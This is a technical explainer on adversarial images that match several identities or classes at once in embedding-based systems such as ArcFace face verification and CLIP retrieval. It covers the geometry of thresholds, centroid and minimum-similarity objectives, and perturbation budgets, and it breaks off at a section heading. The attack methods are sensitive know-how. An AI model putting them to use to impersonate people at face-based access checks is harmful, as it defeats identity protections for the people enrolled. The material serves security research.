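# Adversarial inputs that match several classes at once, and what they show about class overlap in embeddings

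## What does it mean for one input to count as several classes?

A multi-class adversarial example is an altered input, usually an image, that a machine-learning model treats as a member of several classes at once. In *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security* (2026), Nazari made one from a photograph of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, changing the pixels so little that the picture still looks like him. ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, accepts the altered photograph as a match for each of John Lennon, Paul McCartney, George Harrison and Ringo Starr.

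A system that had to pick one name per photograph could not produce this result. ArcFace can, because a system built on it never picks from a list of names. It measures how close two photographs lie to each other and calls them the same person if they are close enough. (Hinton and the Beatles were a favourable pairing, and some others that Nazari tried worked less reliably.)

### Embeddings and the distance between them

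A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of brightness values, three per pixel. FaceNet, an older face recognition model, takes a picture 160 pixels square, or 76,800 values. Its neural network reduces these to 512 numbers, called the picture's embedding. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each picture becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. An embedding is also called "features", a "representation" or, in face recognition, a "template".

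The positions of the points relative to each other matter more than the individual numbers, which rarely mean much. Training adjusts the network until photographs of one person land close together and photographs of different people land further apart. Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023) point out in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* that this arrangement also has to hold for people who weren't in the training data, since a phone or a border gate is mostly used by such people.

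Two measures of closeness are common. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points. Most current face models rescale every embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere, and then either measure determines the other:

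‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

Two embeddings at a right angle are thus √2, or about 1.41, apart. Under Nazari's stricter setting for ArcFace, two photographs count as the same person when their embeddings are at most 1.132 apart. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.36, or an angle of about 69 degrees, which is wider than "match" might suggest.

### Altering an input

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an image deliberately altered to mislead a model. The alteration is called the perturbation. A targeted attack is harder than a non-targeted one because it must cause a particular error rather than any error.

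Attackers work under a perturbation budget, because without one they could swap in a photograph of the target. The budget often limits how much any single pixel value may change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, set this limit at 0.03 of the full brightness range, or about 8 levels out of 255. They found the changes visually negligible up to that size and plainly visible above 0.05. Other researchers limit the total size of the change instead, so budgets from different papers are not always directly comparable.

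What the attacker knows matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the output. The Hinton photograph came from a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and typically builds the image on a different model, hoping it will also work on the target. Wang and colleagues use the terms differently. They reserve "white box" for an attacker who also has the exact photograph stored in the system, and use "grey box" when the attacker knows the model but has only another picture of the same person. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers a case between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker cannot see inside the target system but can buy the commercial face recognition service behind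 it and query that.

A targeted attack can aim at an output label or at an embedding. To target a label, the attacker chooses a class from the model's list and adjusts the pixels until that class scores highest, wherever the embedding ends up. To target an embedding, the attacker chooses a point in the embedding space and adjusts the pixels to move the picture's embedding towards it. Sabour and colleagues took this approach early on with what they called feature adversaries. Nazari and colleagues do it by repeating a loop 1,000 times. In each pass, they compute the picture's current embedding, measure its distance to the chosen point, work out how each pixel affects that distance, take a small step that shortens it, and cut back any change that exceeds the allowed limit.

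The chosen point needs no label, and no existing photograph has to map to it. The attacker can therefore first search for a point close enough to several people's embeddings, then change the pixels.

### Four decision rules

An embedding belongs to a class only when some rule assigns it to one, so what "several classes at once" means depends on the rule.

An image classifier usually gives every class in a fixed list a probability and returns the class with the highest one. Unless there is an exact tie, only one class can come first, and since the probabilities add up to 1, no two classes can both exceed one half. An attacker who wants the input to count as several classes can therefore only arrange the ranking below the first class, for example by choosing which classes fill the top five places. This matters when an application uses the top five.

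Photo-tagging systems more often use independent yes/no labels. "Dog", "beach" and "bicycle" each have their own score and cut-off, and one score does not have to fall when another rises. It is normal for a picture to receive several labels, so only false labels, or a combination that the picture does not contain, can reveal an attack.

A face verification system stores an embedding when a person enrols, computes a new one when someone asks for access, and accepts if the similarity between the two exceeds a fixed threshold. (Many papers state the same test as a distance below a limit.) The system compares the new embedding with each stored person separately, so the result for one person does not affect the result for another. In ordinary classification, an altered photograph of Alice that passes for Bob has usually stopped passing for Alice. In face recognition it may still match both, and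 *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls such pictures multi-identity samples. Nazari and colleagues note that a picture built to match Bob may also match Carol, whom the attacker wanted to avoid. An attacker may also want to match several people on purpose, but Wang and colleagues note that an image that has to stay within the distance limit for every target cannot be extremely close to any one of them.

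Operators of such a system choose the threshold by its false match rate, the share of pairs of photographs from different people that the system wrongly accepts. Paik and colleagues test systems at rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST lowered the required rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, as Biometric Update reported. Even at 1 in 10,000, a system that compares a photograph with those of 10,000 strangers will on average wrongly match one of them without any attacker involved.

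Nearest-item search ranks stored items by their similarity to a query and returns the closest. Each query has only one top result, but the same item can rank first for many queries. When an attacker alters a stored item, the queries for which it ranks first count as its "classes". The item only has to be more similar to the query than the other stored items are, so it doesn't need to reach a fixed level of similarity. Some items, known as hubs, rank first for unusually many queries even without being altered.

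Face identification, where a system looks for a person among many enrolled ones, can allow one match or several. Paik and colleagues treat it as a series of threshold tests, any number of which may succeed. A system that reported only the nearest enrolled person would give the Hinton photograph a single name.

The number of classes an input counts as can depend on the rule used. In a small example, four classes have reference embeddings at right angles to one another, and an altered input has an embedding with coordinates 0.62, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.17 along those four directions. The embedding's length is 1 to within rounding, so the coordinates are also its cosine similarities to the four classes.

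| Class | Cosine similarity | Distance | Highest score wins | Threshold of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.87 | winner | match |
| B | 0.58 | 0.92 | no | match |
| C | 0.50 | 1.00 | no | match |
| D | 0.17 | 1.29 | no | no match |

The input counts as one class under the first rule and as three under a threshold close to ArcFace's. With a threshold of 0.55, the same input matches only A and B, and at 0.60 it matches only A. Suppose that A to D are search queries and the altered input is a stored item. If the best genuine result for each query has a similarity of 0.45, the altered item ranks first for A, B and C, but if the best genuine results reach 0.70, it ranks first for none of the four queries.

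### Overlapping acceptance and overlapping data

The Hinton photograph does not show that ArcFace fails to distinguish the four Beatles from one another, because there are two kinds of overlap and one does not imply the other.

The acceptance region of a class is the set of embeddings that the decision rule counts as that class. With a threshold rule, this region is a round cap on the sphere, centred on the class's stored embedding. Acceptance overlap is any part of the space that lies in the acceptance regions of several classes, even if no real example falls there. Data overlap means that real examples of different classes fall in the same part of the space.

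Suppose two people's embeddings centre on points 90 degrees apart, and every photograph of each person lands within 10 degrees of that person's centre. Any photograph of one is then at least 70 degrees from any photograph of the other. If the system accepts two embeddings as a match when they are within 69 degrees, it never confuses the two people, and it would score perfectly on a test of real pairs. But the point halfway between the two centres is at most 55 degrees from every photograph of either person, so it matches all of them. The two people's acceptance regions therefore overlap at that point, although no photograph of either person is closer to it than 35 degrees.

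Nazari calls a region of the embedding space "dense" when many unrelated identities fall within the threshold of a single point. The term can mislead because it suggests that many real faces lie close together, while the definition only requires acceptance overlap. A point with nothing near it can qualify if the threshold is loose enough.

The embeddings of two classes can also overlap when their acceptance regions do not. When a classifier picks the class with the highest score, acceptance regions can overlap only along their borders. If the network scatters its embeddings of huskies among its embeddings of wolves, the classifier will still draw a border through the mixture and misclassify some of each.

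### Three things with similar names

A universal perturbation is one change that an attacker can add to many different images. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) tests whether a single perturbation can make several photographs of the attacker, in different poses and lighting, match one chosen victim. Success falls quickly as the number of photographs grows. A multi-class adversarial example is different because it is a single input that matches many targets. Confusingly, Wang and colleagues use "universal attack" for a single face that matches many people.

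The term "multi-target" is even more misleading. *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a generator, a neural network that produces adversarial examples. Earlier generators could each target only one class, so targeting every class in a 1,000-class classifier took 1,000 generators. The new generator takes the target class as an input along with the image, so a single network can target any of the classes. But each image it produces is still meant for only one class. The paper's illustrations show separate altered copies of a picture for "academic gown", "banjo" and "basketball".

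Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, replace the class label with an example image and train the generator to imitate that image's internal features, which lets it target classes absent from its training. On 800 such classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it hit the intended class 63% of the time against a classifier whose weights it had trained on, while a generator steered by labels did so less than 0.1% of the time. This is good evidence that targeting features is flexible, but each picture still has only one target. Likewise, the "multi-target impersonation" in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) consists of 5,000 separate attacks, 1,000 on each of five people.

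Data poisoning by feature collision is closer in method to multi-class adversarial examples. The attacker alters a training image so that its embedding matches that of another image, but leaves its label unchanged. The aim is for a model trained on the altered image to misclassify the other one. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish poisoning, which tampers with what a model learns, from evasion, which feeds a misleading input to a trained model. Multi-class adversarial examples are a form of evasion.

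*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) describes a face image that resembles two people, A and B. An attacker places it in a database as B's stored photograph, and A can then pass as B at the camera. This works because the stored image's embedding lies close enough to those of both faces. Although the attack is described with the word "poison", it is a borderline case, since it leaves the recognition network unchanged.

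## When does geometry alone let one point match several classes?

The point halfway between two people's embeddings can match both of them. The same construction works for things other than faces and for more than two classes. A few lines of algebra, with no data, give the number of classes one point can match. The calculation treats each class as a single vector of length 1, such as the embedding of the one photograph that a face recognition system stores for each person. It doesn't show whether any image maps to the points it finds in the embedding space.

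### The best shared point

Take k classes with unit vectors v₁ to vₖ, and suppose that every pair of them has the same cosine r. Let s be the sum of the vectors. Multiplying s by itself gives k products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and k(k − 1) products of two different vectors, each equal to r:

‖s‖² = k + k(k − 1)r = k(1 + (k − 1)r)

Multiplying s by one of the class vectors gives a single 1 and k − 1 copies of r:

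s · vᵢ = 1 + (k − 1)r

Dividing the second expression by the length of s gives the cosine between each class and the normalised average, which is the centroid rescaled to length 1:

cos(s, vᵢ) = √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

No other point has a higher cosine with all k classes at once. For any unit vector x, the lowest of its k cosines is at most their average, x · s / k. That average is at most ‖s‖ / k, which is the same square root.

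When the classes are at right angles, r is 0 and the formula becomes 1/√k. Pythagoras' theorem gives the same limit. A unit vector's cosines with directions at right angles are its coordinates along them, so their squares add up to at most 1, and the smallest of k squares is at most 1/k. In the small example with classes A to D, the input's squared cosines already added up to 1, and it missed D. An attacker can raise the score for D only by lowering the others, but if all four cosines are equal, each is 0.50, and the input matches all four classes at a threshold of 0.36. In terms of distance, if four people's embeddings are at right angles, one point lies 1.00 from each of them, well inside ArcFace's stricter limit of 1.132.

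That limit is a cosine of about 0.359. A point can match k classes at right angles to one another only if 1/√k is at least 0.359, so k can be at most 1/0.359², or about 7.7. Seven classes can share a point at a cosine of 0.378 and a distance of 1.115. Eight would need a distance of 1.137, which is 0.005 over the limit.

Because the threshold is squared, small changes to it matter a good deal. Nazari reports two distance thresholds for each face model, the nearest ones on either side of a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The strict threshold produced no false matches in the test, and the loose one produced about 3 in 1,000. The cosines and class counts below follow from those distances.

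| Model | Strict distance | Cosine | Most right-angled classes | Loose distance | Cosine | Most right-angled classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1.132 | 0.36 | 7 | 1.242 | 0.23 | 19 |
| CosFace | 1.132 | 0.36 | 7 | 1.262 | 0.20 | 24 |
| AdaFace-IR101 | 1.175 | 0.31 | 10 | 1.274 | 0.19 | 28 |
| AdaFace-ViT | 1.170 | 0.32 | 10 | 1.251 | 0.22 | 21 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 0.958 | 0.54 | 3 | 1.008 | 0.49 | 4 |

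Loosening the CosFace threshold by about 11% more than triples the count. The table does not show which models are easier to attack, because all the counts are calculated using right angles.

### Separating every pair does not separate the regions

The designer of a face recognition system wants no two people to match each other, so their stored embeddings must be further apart than the threshold angle, which is about 69 degrees for ArcFace (a cosine of 0.36). *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (Razeghi, 2026) shows that for any positive cosine threshold, the number of directions that can stay this far apart grows exponentially with the dimension. For a cosine of 0.36 and 512 dimensions, its lower bound is more than 10¹⁵. *ArcFace* (2018) similarly argues that in 512 dimensions, if people's centres were spread evenly, the angle between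 the nearest two would fall only slowly as the number of people grew.

In *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities*, Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026) aimed to use this spare room to give AI agents and robots faces that no system would mistake for a real person's. They placed 10 million invented identities among 360,232 real ones in an ArcFace model's embedding space. At a cosine threshold of 0.391, no invented identity matched a real one or another invented one. They estimate that the space has room for at least 74 billion identities that don't match each other.

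Keeping the acceptance regions apart is much harder. With a threshold angle of θ, two regions are disjoint only if their centres are more than 2θ apart, because otherwise the point halfway between the centres falls in both regions. For ArcFace's strict threshold, 2θ is 138 degrees, a cosine of about −0.74.

Very few directions can all be that far apart. The squared length of s cannot be negative, so the average cosine among k unit vectors is at least −1/(k − 1), and at least one pair must have a cosine that high. Bodmann and Haas (2017), in *Low frame coherence via zero-mean tensor embeddings*, credit this bound to the mathematician R. A. Rankin, who derived it for this problem of fitting caps on a sphere. Two vectors can be 180 degrees apart, but among three, some pair is at most 120 degrees apart, which is less than the required 138. At this threshold, some acceptance regions must therefore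 overlap whenever there are three or more classes, in any number of dimensions. The same is true of the 10 million invented identities, whose threshold of 0.391 would require 134 degrees between every two of them.

Setting the best possible cosine, −1/(k − 1), against the required one, cos 2θ, gives the threshold that k disjoint regions need. If τ is the cosine threshold, cos 2θ equals 2τ² − 1, and the condition becomes

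τ > √((k − 2) / (2(k − 1)))

| Classes with disjoint regions | Cosine threshold must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| no limit on the number | 0.71 |

The last value is 1/√2 (about 0.71), a threshold angle of 45 degrees. At this threshold, one point can always match two classes if there are more than d + 1 classes in d dimensions, because a second part of Rankin's result guarantees that some pair is no more than 90 degrees apart. Slightly above this threshold, large numbers of disjoint regions become possible. At 0.80, the bound that Razeghi uses allows more than a billion in 512 dimensions.

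Current face recognition systems would reject too many genuine users at such a strict threshold. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* examined three systems and found that embeddings of different people lie nearly at right angles, while those of the same person are only modestly closer. Razeghi tested three recognition models on computer-generated faces. For the best model, with a threshold of about 0.40, only 70 of 200 generated people had at least 95% of their own picture pairs accepted. Scores can be higher on easier photographs. In *A secure and private ensemble matcher using multi-vault obfuscated templates* (2024), pairs of the same person from the small AT&T face collection mostly scored between 0.8 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 might therefore be workable where a system controls pose and lighting, but hardly for snapshots.

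Nazari's Joint-Threshold test searches for one embedding that matches several randomly chosen people. Its ideal is a space in which people's regions do not overlap. No such space exists for three or more people at this threshold, which affects how to interpret a successful attack on a few people.

### A common direction removes the limit

So far the number of classes that one point can match has stayed small because 1/√k keeps falling. If the classes lean even slightly toward a common direction, the fall stops. Squaring the shared-point formula and rearranging it gives

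cos² = r + (1 − r)/k

As k grows, the second term vanishes and the cosine approaches √r.

| Number of classes | Shared cosine, r = 0 | Shared cosine, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| limit | 0 | 0.45 |

If every pair of classes has a cosine similarity of r = 0.2, the classes are 78 degrees apart and do not match each other at a threshold of 0.36. Their centroid still matches every class, however many classes there are.

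*Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026), a paper on search systems, models each vector as the sum of a part along a common axis and a remainder at right angles to it. Every vector has the same cosine ρ with the axis. If the remainders are unrelated, two vectors agree only in the part along the axis, so their average cosine r is ρ². The axis therefore has a cosine of √r with every vector. For any r between 0 and 1, √r is larger than r, so the axis is closer to each class than the classes are to one another.

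One point can match an unlimited number of classes as soon as √r reaches the threshold, or equivalently when r reaches τ². For a threshold of 0.36 this happens at an average cosine of only 0.13. Below that, the largest number is (1 − r)/(τ² − r), rounded down, and it climbs steeply:

| Cosine between classes | Most classes one point can match at 0.36 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 10 |
| 0.08 | 18 |
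| 0.10 | 30 |
| 0.13 or more | no limit |

Researchers call this leaning "anisotropy." *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it in two ways: as the mean cosine between randomly paired embeddings, and as the length of the average embedding divided by the embeddings' average length. For unit vectors, the second measure is essentially the square root of the first, or √r. Chance alone would produce very little anisotropy, since the cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by only 1/√512, or about 0.04. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compared average cosines inside Transformers with those expected from evenly scattered vectors, and found the Transformers' values far too high to be due to chance.

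Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured r for 5,000 pictures and captions. It was 0.56 for ResNet-18, an image classifier, and 0.47 and 0.51 for the image and text halves of CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and captions in a shared space. The values of √r are 0.75, 0.69 and 0.71. Much of this does not depend on what the networks learned, since the average cosine was 0.99 in a ResNet with random weights. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower r for CLIP, about 0.3 within pictures and within captions, which still puts √r at 0.55.

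The relevant r is the cosine among the targets. In the SpLiCE measurements, pictures clustered together and so did captions, but the average cosine between pictures and captions was close to zero. Placing a picture at the centre of the picture embeddings would therefore not raise its cosine with captions. To benefit from the direction the captions share, its embedding would have to move to the captions' region of the space.

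How strongly embeddings lean in a common direction varies by model, and the word "anisotropy" has two meanings. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) objects to average cosine as a measure of anisotropy because it records only how far the mean of the data lies from the origin. Once the mean is subtracted, the average cosine is zero whatever the shape of the cloud. For a point that matches several classes, however, the mean is what matters. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) uses the word for variance concentrated in a few directions. Parupudi tested nineteen text encoders and found that the fine-tuned ones commonly used for search are well spread.

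Face embeddings as a whole share little common direction, since the angles between different people's embeddings centre on 90 degrees, but those of a particular group can share more. In the AT&T collection, different people mostly had similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 with each other, but between −0.25 and 0.25 with randomly generated faces. *A secure and private ensemble matcher using multi-vault obfuscated templates* attributes this to structural similarities among the faces of one dataset. That much shared direction would be enough for one point to match the whole collection at a threshold of 0.36, although some pairs of different people in it would already match each other.

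The common direction has a different effect when a system ranks items without a threshold. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* proves that, in its model, the strength of this direction does not change the order of ordinary items, because they all have the same component along it and their scores all rise by the same amount. But an attacker's item placed exactly along the common direction scores √r with every query, so it ranks first whenever the best genuine result scores below √r.

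### What a point that matches many classes implies about them

The argument also runs backwards. If one point has a cosine of at least τ with each of k classes, the average pairwise cosine among those classes must be at least

(kτ² − 1) / (k − 1)

This holds even if some pairs are more similar than others, with r as the average cosine over pairs, because the lowest cosine is at most ‖s‖ / k for any set of unit vectors. At ArcFace's strict threshold, the minimum r for seven classes is slightly below zero, so a face can match seven people whose embeddings are not close to one another on average. The minimum rises to 0.08 for 20 classes, 0.12 for 100, and 0.128 for 1,000.

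Geometry alone therefore leads us to expect that a point can match a few classes, even when the model separates people perfectly. For a point to match a hundred, either the whole space must share a common direction or those hundred classes must crowd together in one patch. The average cosine over all classes can help distinguish these cases. If it is also about 0.12, the common direction is enough to explain the matches, whereas an average near zero suggests a patch.

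"Crowd" is a strong word for what the bound demands. An average cosine of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees, compared with 90 for unrelated directions and 69 for a match. All hundred people could still be strangers to each other as far as the system is concerned. (How the number that a single point can match compares with the number that the space can hold is a separate calculation, which Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, attempt.)

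### Neural collapse, the most even arrangement

One might hope to escape the overlap by spreading the classes as widely as possible. Image classifiers often come close to doing this without being told to. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven datasets and carried on long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The embeddings of each class shrank toward a single point, their average. The class averages, measured from the overall mean, moved to equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine between every two of the C classes of

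r = −1/(C − 1)

By Rankin's bound, C classes cannot be spread any wider. For ten classes the angle is 96 degrees, and for a thousand it is barely more than 90. Putting this r into the shared-point formula for k of the C classes gives

cos = √((C − k) / (k(C − 1)))

For k = C, the result is zero because the vectors cancel out, so no point is close to all of them. For smaller groups, the result is almost the same as before. With ten classes, one point can have a cosine of 0.41 with four of them or 0.33 with five, so it can match at most four at a threshold of 0.36. With a thousand classes, it can match seven, the same as with right angles.

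Neural collapse is thus an unusually clear example of acceptance overlap without data overlap. In the limit, all examples of a class sit on one point, far from every other class, yet a threshold rule would still accept some points as seven classes. Papyan and colleagues found that the classifiers in the experiment instead chose, in effect, the class with the nearest average, so classes could overlap only along the borders between them. How freely an attacker can reorder the classes ranked below the first depends on the classifier's weights.

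The formula has two limits. First, it applies to embeddings after the overall mean has been subtracted. A system that compares the original embeddings keeps that mean, so a network can show neural collapse and a strong common direction at the same time. Second, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, point out that the even arrangement exists only for up to d + 1 classes in d dimensions, or 513 in a 512-dimensional space. Face recognition and search involve far more classes. When the team trained a network with a 10-dimensional embedding on 100 classes, it approached an arrangement that keeps each class as far as possible from all the others taken together, but in which pairs of classes are no longer equally far apart. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to end up closer than cats and trucks, and forcing a different assignment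 of classes to positions made the models worse. One point can therefore match more classes from a related group than from a random selection.

### Where real embeddings break the assumptions

Pairwise cosines vary between real classes. The mean cosine between a set of unit vectors and their normalised centroid still equals the length of the centroid before normalisation, but individual classes can fall well below that mean. Suppose three classes have pairwise cosines of 0.5 and a fourth is at right angles to all of them. The centroid has a cosine of 0.76 with each of the three but only 0.38 with the fourth, while a point that gives the fourth more weight has a cosine of 0.63 with all four. An attacker can therefore often improve on the centroid by searching for a better point. Choosing which classes to target also helps, because even among randomly scattered directions, some groups have slightly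 positive cosines on average. A group with an average cosine of 0.04 already raises the ceiling from seven classes to ten.

Real embeddings also don't fill the sphere evenly. Ji and colleagues found that 269 of the 512 directions held more than 95% of the variance among their 360,232 people. The limit of 1/√k doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, as long as there are enough for k right angles, but the frequency of chance resemblances does. Terhörst and colleagues give a distance of 1.12, a cosine of about 0.37, as the threshold at which current face models wrongly accept 1 pair in 10,000. If people were scattered evenly over 512 dimensions, fewer than 1 pair in 10¹⁷ would be that close. With 269 dimensions, it would be about 1 in 8 billion. So some pairs of real people are far closer together than even scattering would place them, and a model that assumes right angles doesn't account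 for these pairs.

The last simplification is to represent each class by a single vector. This is accurate for a system that compares a new picture with one stored photograph, provided that the attacker knows that photograph's embedding. Otherwise the spread of a person's pictures matters, and it can be large. For each of the 200 generated people, Razeghi drew a cap that held 95% of their pictures, then checked whether the caps were small enough and far enough apart to guarantee correct decisions for all pictures inside them. No pair of people passed with any of the three models. This spread reduces the attacker's margin. If a picture lies at an angle α from the centre of its class, in a direction unrelated to the shared point, its cosine with that point is the centre's cosine multiplied by cos α. Four classes at right angles to each other have a shared point whose cosine with each centre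 is 0.50, but a photograph 45 degrees off centre in such a direction has a cosine of only 0.35 with that point, just below a match threshold of 0.36.

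## How is one input steered toward several targets?

A point that matches several targets is useful to an attacker only if some image maps to it or near it. Many attacks therefore choose a point in the embedding space first, then alter an image until its embedding approaches that point. Others adjust the pixels directly to match all the targets at once. Both approaches need an objective, a single number that scores each candidate point or image. The objective determines which targets the attack gives up when it cannot match them all.

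### Point first, pixels second

The first stage uses only vectors. The second stage is the usual loop, which changes the pixels in small steps to move the image's embedding toward a chosen one, clipping each step to the perturbation budget.

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes single images that fit many captions. The method clips each pixel to a fixed range around its starting value. On a scale of 0 to 255, with a budget of 15, a pixel that starts at 120 has to stay between 105 and 135. Each of the 1,000 steps moves the pixels up or down by one level, and a pixel that leaves its range goes back to the nearest permitted value.

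The image's embedding rarely matches the target point exactly. Nazari searched for nine points that together matched as many as possible of the 5,749 people in a collection, then turned each point into a face image, with a budget more than three times that of the Hinton photograph. How many people the images matched depended heavily on the face detector, the program that finds and crops the face before the network embeds it. With the detector MTCNN, the images matched 88–97% as many people as the points had, but with RetinaFace they matched only 32–55% as many. Nazari treats the coverage of the points as the fundamental measure, and better image generation may well narrow the gap. But that coverage can overstate what an attacker can do with an image today by a factor of three.

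The direct method moves the altered image's embedding toward the targets' embeddings without first choosing a point to aim for. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) draw a small random batch of target photographs and compute the average distance from their embeddings to the altered image's. They adjust the image to reduce this average, clip the change to 10 levels out of 255, and repeat with a new batch for up to 5,000 rounds. Changing the batch each round fits the image to a population rather than a short list of people, which suits an attacker who hopes to match strangers.

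The methods can differ when the budget is too tight for the image to reach the ideal point. The second stage of the two-stage method treats all misses of the same size equally, even if one still matches every target and another loses two of them. A direct objective distinguishes these cases. However, the two-stage method lets the attacker check whether a shared point exists before changing any pixels, and choose that point using an objective that has no gradient.

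### Averages lead to the centroid

The simplest objective is the average squared distance to the targets. Let v₁ to vₖ be the target embeddings, m their centroid, and x the embedding of the altered input. Each difference splits into two parts:

x − vᵢ = (x − m) + (m − vᵢ)

Squaring this and averaging over the targets gives

(1/k) Σ ‖x − vᵢ‖² = ‖x − m‖² + (1/k) Σ ‖vᵢ − m‖²

The cross terms cancel because the differences m − vᵢ add up to zero. The last term measures how spread out the targets are and doesn't contain x, so the attacker can reduce the average only by moving x closer to m. Average cosine similarity is also highest when x points in the direction of m, because for vectors of length 1 the average of x · vᵢ is x · m.

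With this objective, the direct method and the two-stage method are therefore the same calculation. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) uses the centroid of 100 search queries to make adversarial hubs, which are stored items that rank first for thousands of queries. The paper recommends the centroid because it avoids the heavy computation of optimising against each query. Since the two methods are equivalent, this shortcut loses no accuracy as long as the attacker wants to maximise average similarity.

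Amada and colleagues average the distances without squaring them, so the point that minimizes this average is the geometric median. Squaring gives distant targets a stronger pull than near ones. Without squaring, every target pulls equally, so a few outliers have less influence. The difference hardly matters on ordinary search queries. Zhang and colleagues' altered image ranked first for 85.1% of test queries when aimed at the centroid, 85.3% when aimed at the geometric median, and 84.0% when aimed at a centroid that leaves out the outliers.

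Aiming at the medoid, the real query closest to the others, instead of the centroid lowered the figure to 11.8%. The shared-point formula explains most of this drop. If queries have an average cosine of r with each other, a typical query has an average cosine of only r with the rest, while the centroid has about √r.

### Raising the worst match

Steering an input toward the average of several targets can miss one of them. Suppose three targets lie on a circle at 0°, 10° and 90°, and the system accepts a cosine of at least 0.6, or an angle of up to 53°. Because two of the targets are close together, the average direction lies nearer to them, at about 31°. That is 59° from the third target, too far to match it, although other directions match all three.

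| Objective | Best direction | Cosine with 0° | Cosine with 10° | Cosine with 90° | Matches at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average squared distance | 31° | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Lowest average distance | 10° | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Highest minimum similarity | 45° | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Most matches | any from 37° to 53° | 0.60–0.80 | 0.73–0.89 | 0.60–0.80 | 3 |

The minimum-similarity objective scores a candidate by its worst match:

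maximise over x: minᵢ cos(x, vᵢ)

Freiberger and colleagues optimize an image's pixels directly to raise its lowest similarity to any of the target captions. They chose the minimum over a sum or an average to avoid images that fit a few captions very well and the rest badly. At each step, the gradient comes only from the caption with the lowest similarity. Once that caption's score rises above another's, the next step uses the new lowest one.

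In the embedding space, this objective has an exact solution. For any set of weights that are not negative and add up to 1, the lowest cosine is at most the weighted average of the cosines, which is at most the length of the weighted average of the target vectors. The tightest of these limits is also attainable:

best minimum cosine = the smallest possible value of ‖w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ‖

This holds whenever the smallest length is above zero, and the best point then lies in the direction of that shortest average. In the circle example, the weights are one half each for 0° and 90° and zero for 10°, and the length is 0.707. When all pairs of targets are equally similar, the weights are equal and the best point is the centroid. Finding the weights is a standard quadratic optimisation problem, so the attacker can compute the ideal point for a short list of known targets without trial and error. Finding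 pixels that produce that point is harder, because the network that maps pixels to embeddings is not a simple function.

Working only on the worst match can also make the steps erratic, because the worst-matched target may keep changing. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromise that gives each term a weight, raises the weights of terms that are doing badly, and penalizes weights that are far from equal. Without the penalty, the method follows only the worst term, and as the penalty grows, it approaches an ordinary average.

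Their experiments concern images that must fool several models, or survive several transformations, rather than match several targets, but the mathematical problem has the same form. On four classifiers of handwritten digits, images made with equal weights fooled all four 48% of the time, and adjusting the weights raised this to 90%. Two of the classifiers were harder to fool, and equal weighting did too little to fool them, much as the 31° direction does too little to match the third target.

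Minimum similarity is a poor objective when no point can match every target. If the threshold in the circle example rises from 0.6 to 0.75, no direction matches all three targets. The centroid direction still matches two, but the 45° direction matches only the target at 10°, because it gives up one match to move closer to a target it still can't match. Minimum similarity therefore suits an attacker who must match every person on a short list, but not one who wants to match as many people as possible out of thousands.

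### Counting the matches

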